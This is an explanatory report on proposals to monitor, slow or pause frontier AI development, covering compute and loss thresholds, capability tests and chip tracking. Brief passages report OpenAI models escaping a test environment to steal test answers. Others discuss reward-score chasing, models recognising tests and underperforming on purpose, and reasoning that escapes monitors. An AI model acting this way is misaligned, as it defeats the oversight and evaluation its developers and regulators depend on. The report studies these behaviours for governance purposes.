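# Monitoring, Limiting and Pausing Advanced AI: Institutions, Compute Controls and the Question of Who Holds Power

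## What slowing or stopping advanced AI would require

Governments, AI companies and researchers have proposed systems to monitor the development of advanced artificial intelligence, limit its pace and halt it if necessary. The proposals concern frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Some proposals would only slow the growth of capabilities, which people in the field call pacing. Others would allow a pause, a temporary stop to the training of more capable models. A 2023 petition called for a pause. By September 2026, leaders of the biggest American AI companies had expressed support for slower development, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a statement saying that the tools to slow it do not yet exist.

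What those tools would have to do depends on how developers build a frontier model and what they need in order to build it.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, or weight, which a training algorithm adjusts whenever the network gets an example wrong. Nobody programs the model's abilities by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, pretraining is the stage that needs the most computing. The network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and sound and learns general patterns from them. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, through further training on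 chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference.

For a decade, most gains in ability came from bigger training runs. Since the start of 2025, a growing share has come from post-training, where developers teach models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and from inference, where models can solve harder problems by computing for longer. A limit on pretraining alone would therefore leave both of these routes to better models open. Abilities also spread by distillation, the training of a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, since it needs a better model to copy from, but it lets rivals acquire an ability cheaply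 after another developer has paid to create it.

All of this requires compute, the computing capacity supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. A training run is usually measured by its total FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary for lawyers. Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts use as a common unit for adding up different kinds of chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training. If a run achieves 40 per cent of that peak, 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 H100s working for a little over three months.

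### Why the proposals centre on chips

Developers of advanced AI need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares these inputs as points of control on four criteria: whether outsiders can detect the input, whether its holder can keep others from using it, whether regulators can measure it, and how few suppliers provide it. The paper rates compute high on all four and no other input high on any.

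These are judgements rather than measurements. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in a large building that needs permits and a grid connection. Whoever holds a chip can cut off a user, and a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. But anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Researchers' talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to them.

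The same paper acknowledges several weak points. A state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. Training spread over many scattered sites would be harder to detect if it became practical, and by 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* already described such methods as having reduced many projects' dependence on large central facilities. That matters more for smaller developers than for the frontier, where a training run still needs tens of thousands of chips. Controlling chips also works much better for limiting training than for limiting use. A single copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips, so counting data centres does little to contain a model once its weights have leaked or its developer has published them.

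Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* traces chip production through a small number of suppliers. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips. All but Huawei send their designs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, whose plants, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce most of the high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component. TSMC then joins memory and processor in a single package and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, essentially controls the capacity for that step too. The finished chips go into data centres. Outside China, a few cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own most of the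 data centres that can train a large model and rent much of the capacity to others.

By the end of 2025 the five largest AI chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66 per cent of the computing capacity. Huawei accounted for about 6 per cent of chips in 2025. It lost access to TSMC under US export controls and now uses a separate manufacturing chain. If governments enforced a rule at TSMC, it would cover nearly every new chip that frontier developers buy, but none of Huawei's.

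It also would not reach the 20 million chips already sold. This problem would ease somewhat with time. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it, and the capacity that the industry adds each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, so older chips soon become a small part of the total. During a short pause, however, they would still provide most of the available computing capacity.

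### Five jobs

Under any arrangement for slowing or stopping AI, someone must choose what to limit, observe what developers are doing, decide when a restriction begins and ends, stop work that breaks it, and respond to parties that cheat.

The choice of limit determines what others have to monitor. The limit can be a compute threshold, where a rule applies above a certain amount of training compute, or a capability threshold, where the rule applies once a model reaches a certain level of measured ability, regardless of how much compute the developer used. Compute is easier to measure, but it is a less direct indicator of what people are worried about.

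A satellite can find a data centre, but it cannot show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Two claims that seem to conflict can therefore both be right. Sastry and colleagues call AI supercomputers highly detectable, while Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued in 2026 that developers can conceal a training run far more easily than a state can conceal a missile silo. Anthropic also distinguishes detecting a run from the harder task of verifying that others have stopped, which a pause requires.

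Decision-making is the part of a pause that technical proposals most often omit. According to Anthropic, a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions have been met. Without a stated condition for lifting it, a pause either becomes permanent or ends when the most impatient party leaves.

To stop a run, an authority could order a company to shut it down or tell a cloud provider to cut the customer off. Sastry and colleagues also describe hardware controls that would limit how many chips can communicate at high speed, let an authority restrict chips remotely, or prevent a risky run from starting without the consent of several parties.

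Another problem is that anyone who secretly continues while the others pause could take the lead, so the temptation to cheat is very large. Detecting cheating does little good unless the others can respond before the cheater's advantage becomes decisive.

Companies, a single state or several states together can do each of these jobs. A workable system might divide them, with outside inspectors working inside the companies, a national regulator making the decisions and an alliance of states controlling the chips. A company can act immediately on its own models. OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026 after a security incident, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But when one company stops alone, the main effect is to change which company leads.

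A state can bind every developer on its territory. The US government showed in June 2026 that it can act abruptly, at least over the use of models, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic suspended both entirely for several weeks. But a state cannot hold back developers abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, therefore treats agreement with authoritarian governments as a separate step from coordination among democracies. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. Several states acting together could remove that limit if each could check what the others were doing.

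### From petition to politics

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Amodei later wrote that the idea had made little sense at the time because nobody could say how to use the extra months. In his view, the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks current models have changed that. His objection is fair against a pause for research, but weaker against one meant to give legislators and the public more time, which he now counts among the benefits of a pause.

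Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, revived the argument in a different form by focusing on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and people do less and less of the work. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a recurring test, Claude had to speed up the code that trains a small model. Its average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

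Anthropic concluded from this that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It said it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and it promised to research ways to verify this. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) agreed with the warning but found the discussion of politics inadequate. He pointed out that Anthropic's analysis never mentions China, that a global pause is impossible without China, and that nobody could enforce one without control over the chip supply chain.

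In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. On 28 July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option of a pause but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,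 and Meta*.

The statement offered little argument. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined three claims it found there: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that an option to pace is a good answer. It found uncertain empirical support for the first and mostly qualitative reasoning for the other two. It also noted that independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in overall capabilities as of August, while Anthropic's own tests did show an acceleration.

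On 12 September Amodei went further and called for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He said explicitly that this meant taking enough time to make models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and did not mean halting training. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed him within nine hours. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, however, accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic, as *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the same day.

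Four positions have come out of this.

- Stop until it is safe: Senator Bernie Sanders is close to this view, since he wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.
- Slow down: Amodei and the company leaders who endorsed him would keep training models, at a rate that lets safety work keep up.
- Keep going under supervision: the Institute for Progress would set thresholds for the riskiest automated research and, once a company crossed one, encourage it to move resources into safety work and wider use of existing AI, while capabilities might still grow much faster than today.
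- Leave it to the market: President Trump wants minimal regulation so that the United States keeps its lead over China, as Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports, and his former official David Sacks has dared the companies to slow down voluntarily if they mean it.

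## What to limit: compute, capability or model quality

Any rule to stop, slow or supervise AI development needs a threshold, and the choice of what to measure determines which developers the rule covers and how easily they can stay below the threshold. Legislators have mostly chosen training compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring how well a model predicts text instead, while Anthropic's leaders want the threshold to depend on what the finished model can do.

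### Compute thresholds

The compute of a training run is a product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. A developer knows roughly what all four numbers will be before the run begins. The great attraction of a compute threshold is that a company can therefore report a run in advance, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is or how to test for it.

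Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so carries systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the presumption is wrong for its model. The Commission can also change the threshold, or impose the same duties on a model trained with less compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. None of these laws limits how large a model anyone may train.

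The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to prevent the creation of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would restrict training compute. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, inspectors would monitor any training run above 10^22 FLOP. The treaty would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP and all training above 10^24. It would also require owners to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. About 30 models, beginning with GPT-4, had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, so the treaty would ban even training on the scale of 2023's frontier models.

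The practical effect of these lines depends on how many chips a developer has. The table again assumes 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip and 40 per cent utilisation, so sixteen chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Training compute | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (draft treaty: monitoring) | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 (draft treaty: ban on post-training) | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
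| 10^24 (draft treaty: ban on all training) | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 (EU) | 50 years | 9.5 months | 3 days |
| 10^26 (California, New York) | 500 years | 8 years | 29 days |

Sixteen H100 chips cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025, and are about as many as a well-funded university laboratory has. Their owner could keep them outside the monitored facilities, but would need five years to reach the general ban's compute threshold. A company with 100,000 chips would reach it within a working day, so finding its data centre would not be enough to enforce the ban. The limits are weakest for post-training, because someone with 16 unmonitored chips and a copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, could pass the 10^23 threshold in six months.

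The arithmetic also assumes a number format. Chips work faster on less precise numbers. In a reply on the LessWrong forum to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov puts the speedup from 8-bit over 16-bit arithmetic at about 2 times on older chips and 4.4 times on Nvidia's Rubin generation. At double speed, the five years in the table become two and a half. A rule that does not specify the format leaves room to dispute the calculation by a factor of two or more.

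A developer could also stay under a compute threshold by splitting training into several runs. If the count restarted with each new version, ten successive runs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the same weights would each fall below the EU's threshold but together total nine times that threshold. The AI Act addresses this by counting cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Applying this rule still requires someone to reconstruct the training history of a model that a developer has trained, distilled and retrained over several years.

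### Why a fixed line erodes

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it is the original amount divided by g^t. With a threefold yearly gain, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP would take 1/27 as much three years later, or about 3.7 × 10^23. The compute needed would fall below the threshold for MIRI's general ban after a little more than two years.

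Nobody can measure g directly. Epoch AI estimates it by comparing the trend in measured capability with data on training compute, then working out statistically how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better software. Nesov guesses that the new pretraining methods of 2026 alone contributed about a factor of three. The rate could increase. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. At a tenfold yearly gain, the gap between the EU's threshold and MIRI's ban would close in one year.

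Developers are already training advanced models with less compute than the American thresholds. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 covered his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to algorithms and said that the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects it to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

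His colleague Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further the same day. He thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but a regulator would learn little from the size of any single run.

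BackslashN called the disclosure really bad news for treaties that rely on counting chips, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov answered that McCandlish had spoken of "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more compute. If Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov guesses, training it with a threefold saving would still take 10^26. The table supports him for now, since a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need eight years to reach that. The disclosure seriously weakens a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but does much less harm to one of 10^24. It also shortens the time for which any particular threshold remains useful.

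Post-training and inference make training compute an even less reliable measure of capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that most governments had written their rules on the assumption that capability comes from larger pretraining runs. A rule that counts all training compute does include reinforcement learning, as McCandlish's figures do, but it counts each FLOP the same as a FLOP of pretraining, although the gain in capability may be quite different. Such a rule leaves out inference altogether, so a model has the same training compute whether it thinks for a second or an hour.

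One remedy is to keep lowering the thresholds. MIRI's draft assigns this to a technical body, which could test new models in secret to see whether the thresholds still hold. Its director-general could change them in an emergency for up to thirty days before the governments in charge had to approve. But lower thresholds cover more ordinary work. A thousand chips reach the monitoring threshold in seven hours, and every further cut brings in smaller companies and university groups. MIRI would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. That is logical, but it would require states to police ideas, which are much harder to find than chips.

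### Pretraining loss

If algorithms make compute a poor guide, a regulator could measure what pretraining achieves rather than what goes into it. Before each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log p over text that the model did not see in training, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perfect prediction gives a loss of zero, while a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, in this case 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

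*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. On this view, surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so the loss, which measures prediction error, should track general ability regardless of the method or how much of the work AI does. Benchmarks stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly, but the loss can keep falling. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

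Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (reading the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers). He expects further transformative capabilities once OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full. The limits would be based on perplexity "and other measurements". OpenAI employees quickly responded that they were not making a specific proposal.

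OpenAI's models are not far from that range. Its newest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has 0.732. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the 13 models for which OpenAI published figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. If the newer pace holds, the unreleased model's successors would enter Pachocki's range in two to three months and fall below it after about four. At the older pace, this would have taken until 2028 or later.

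The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the text OpenAI used to measure loss. That text was a small set from OpenAI's own codebase, and recent models train more heavily on code. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), and a test on other models gives Mowshowitz some support. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* calculated the perplexity of open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and got much the same results on all three.

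Loss per token also can't be compared directly between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token without making them better. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −log p of 180. If one splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. Companies can fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead and testing every model on the same text. Until they do, the published losses of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra don't show which model is stronger.

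#### Where loss and capability part

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the first being that it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning.

To show the gap, he needed a measure of capability. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Models can therefore be compared even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks, much as chess ratings rank players who have never played each other. The table gives Kaplan's figures as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*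 (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the exchange. The losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The three Claude models gained more than 10 points with almost no change in loss.

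Loss and capability also diverge over longer periods. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, during that flat period, and links the acceleration to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In 2026 the loss began to fall sharply, but METR found no acceleration of similar size in the index. A regulator using loss to estimate capability would therefore have needed a different conversion in 2026 than in 2024.

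Ivanov estimated how much a cap on loss would slow capability progress. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their capability scores to the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. A cap on loss would therefore at most halve the pace. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to closed frontier models. The estimate may well overstate the cap's effect, because companies in his sample were free to improve pretraining, whereas companies under a cap would put that effort into post-training.

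#### Gaming the loss

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make its model's loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add another training objective, or let the format of the test text drift from the one the model knows. These changes need not make the model worse after reinforcement learning. Customers do not choose models by their pretraining loss, so nobody outside the company would notice. Making a model look weak on an index of useful abilities is harder, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie about the product.

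Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a deliberately silly example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, in which a model never outputs the letter Z. The model gives probability zero to every token containing that letter. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one Z in the test text makes the loss infinite, however able the model is. The three authors concede that auditors would spot this at once, but worry more about changes with an innocent explanation, such as a new tokenizer or a model that learns to predict several tokens at a time. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and might also train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company had hidden.

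The third objection is that limiting pretraining could make models less safe. If companies cannot improve pretraining, Kaplan expects them to apply far more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its users want. He reported that, in an automated audit of four Claude models given the same post-training, misbehaviour scores fell as the pretrained model grew: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

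This evidence is thin, as Kaplan says. It covers only four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the tests. Lower loss also carries a risk. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models improve too, which may be true, but he offers this as a judgement.

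Under a cap, researchers would also go on finding better training methods that companies couldn't apply to larger models. A thief could take the methods, or a company could break the agreement and catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang, but they would still adopt the proposal, with a reasonable third party to judge compliance, because some delay is worth having and a weak common standard can be improved. They also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a cap on loss has come too late to be the main way of slowing AI development, though it could still serve as an early warning.

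### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold can be based on an ability that people consider dangerous, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems or carrying out AI research unaided. It could also be a score on a general index. Either way, a developer cannot avoid the rule by using more efficient algorithms, because the test measures only what the model can do.

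In September, Amodei proposed pacing the frontier either by limiting the compute companies use for capabilities research or by blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety and security. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes pacing one of five principles for legislation. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei now prefers capability thresholds run by a qualified agency. His reason is that a company can get permission to continue under a capability threshold by improving its safeguards, whereas making its models safer would not raise a compute cap.

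The argument works only if the agency can tell whether the safeguards are good enough. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, says nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and he doubts that anyone soon will. He prefers compute caps because they slow the research itself. Under a limit on finished models, as under a limit on loss, algorithmic improvements accumulate. Larsen and colleagues point out that compute caps have a similar problem, since a company could move its chips back to capabilities research the day the cap ended. But the company would still have to do that research, whereas under the other limits it would already have the improved algorithms.

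Capability is hard to measure. Testers see only how a model performs under particular conditions, and the same model does better with more thinking time, better instructions or better tools. Kaplan's comparison tested Claude models in Anthropic's best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. Scores also carry statistical error. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. That range of nearly seven points is as large as the gap on Anthropic's version of the index between Fable 5.2, at 179.4, and the company's strongest internal model in November, at 186.3. If the law set a limit at a particular score, a company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a model had reached it.

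A developer could keep its model's measured capability under the limit by testing it less thoroughly, without falsifying any results. The model may also recognise the test and deliberately perform below its ability. Fable 5.2's high awareness of being tested therefore matters as much for capability tests as for the audit of its behaviour.

The other weakness of capability tests is that they come late. A company can calculate compute before training and measure loss during it, but it can test a model's finished abilities only once the model exists. By then someone can steal the weights, or the company can put the model to work on its successor. This is the best argument for using the three measures together, with compute to decide who must report, loss to give early warning of a strong model, and capability tests to decide whether it may go further. Kaplan's similar proposal would keep loss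 as an early signal and add a capability index after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much of that research people still do.

### Measuring the pace of development

All the measures so far describe a model. They don't capture how fast a company is developing AI, which matters most if the fear is recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures of that pace and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures.

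- **AI-led research** is the extent to which AI, rather than people, builds the next version of AI. A rising share is the most direct sign of recursive self-improvement.
- **Oversight of agents** covers how well staff can watch what AI agents do on the company's systems and intervene. It matters because the same share of automated research is more dangerous when nobody is checking it.
- **Allocation of compute** concerns where the resources behind more capable models go. Amodei's earlier idea, a limit on compute for capabilities research, could not work without it.

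Anthropic says it expects its numbers would change if companies coordinated on pacing. That makes them useful for checking a slowdown. If a company promised to slow its research and its figures didn't change, outsiders would have reason to ask why.

These figures are also the easiest to manipulate. The share of research that AI performs depends on what counts as research and how much credit goes to the person who set the task. Lines of code are easy to count, but a scientist who chooses one good experiment may contribute more than an agent that writes 10,000 lines. The compute figures depend on how the company labels its own jobs. A run that generates training data for the next model uses the same chips and much the same software as a run that answers customers, and an outsider who sees only the totals could not tell them apart.

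## Counting and locating AI chips

A regulator can enforce a compute limit only on chips it knows about, and nobody has published a complete count of AI chips. The closest is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which uses company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports to estimate how many chips the five largest designers have delivered. Most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. That is precise enough for following the industry, but a treaty would need something closer to an exact count. Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for joint American and Chinese regulation of AI, reportedly assumes that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

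### Keeping the books

Counting would start at the factory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes inspecting chip plants to establish how many chips they make. Inspectors could also compare a plant's figures with those of its suppliers. An H100, for example, uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If the memory makers had delivered 5 million stacks for H100s and the packaging plant reported 900,000 finished chips, 500,000 stacks would be unaccounted for, enough for another 100,000 chips. Some might be in storage and some ruined in assembly, but the plant would have to show them to the inspectors. So few firms make the memory and package the chips that these checks would not take many inspectors.

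Each chip then needs an identity. Anyone can copy or swap a serial number on a casing, but a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip, is much harder to copy. To verify a chip, the registry sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the registry checks the signature against a public record. A counterfeit with the right label but without the key would fail this check.

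After that the registry would work like a ledger:

chips an owner should hold = chips at the last count + chips received − chips passed on − chips destroyed

The manufacturer would register the first buyer, both parties would report every later transfer, and an owner would have to prove that a chip had been destroyed before removing it from the registry. If only sellers reported, a buyer could say that a shipment never arrived. Without proof of destruction, an owner could write off working chips as scrap and sell them. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, because recent sales are so large that retirements hardly change the sum. A registry would have to track retirements, because chips falsely reported as scrap would be well suited to a secret project.

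Counting and locating chips also requires inspections in person. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. These inspections could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

A count of this kind has already revealed a large discrepancy. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling to China, cites reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors from 2023 onwards. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap does not prove that 50,000 chips went to China, but it gives inspectors a specific discrepancy to ask about. It was found only because someone could compare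 import records with a physical count.

A new registry would have to begin with tens of millions of chips already in use. Most would be easy to find, since Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But even with a perfect count from those five, a registry that covered 98.5 per cent of the total would have to find about 95 per cent of the capacity owned by everyone else, including small cloud companies, universities, governments and nearly every owner in China.

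### Searching for undeclared chips

MIRI's draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), assigns the search for AI chips to member states' intelligence and police agencies. The agencies would combine sales records with power monitoring, public information, whistleblowers' reports and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspicious site at another party's request.

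Power use and satellite images work well for finding large sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 125 megawatts before cooling, along with a substation and rows of cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. A cluster of 1,000 needs a little over one megawatt, which would not stand out at an ordinary factory.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret data centres. They also expect anyone breaking a treaty to spread a forbidden run over many sites, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres, perhaps those with 5,000 chips or fewer.

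The search does not have to include phones and home computers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. A government might conceivably take over that many devices, but it could hardly do so in secret.

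### Locating a chip by timing its answers

Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so some proposals would have chips report their own location. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

greatest distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore challenges a chip registered in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia, and receives the answer after 12 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,200 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit would be 1,800 kilometres. The Chinese mainland begins more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the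 chip cannot be there.

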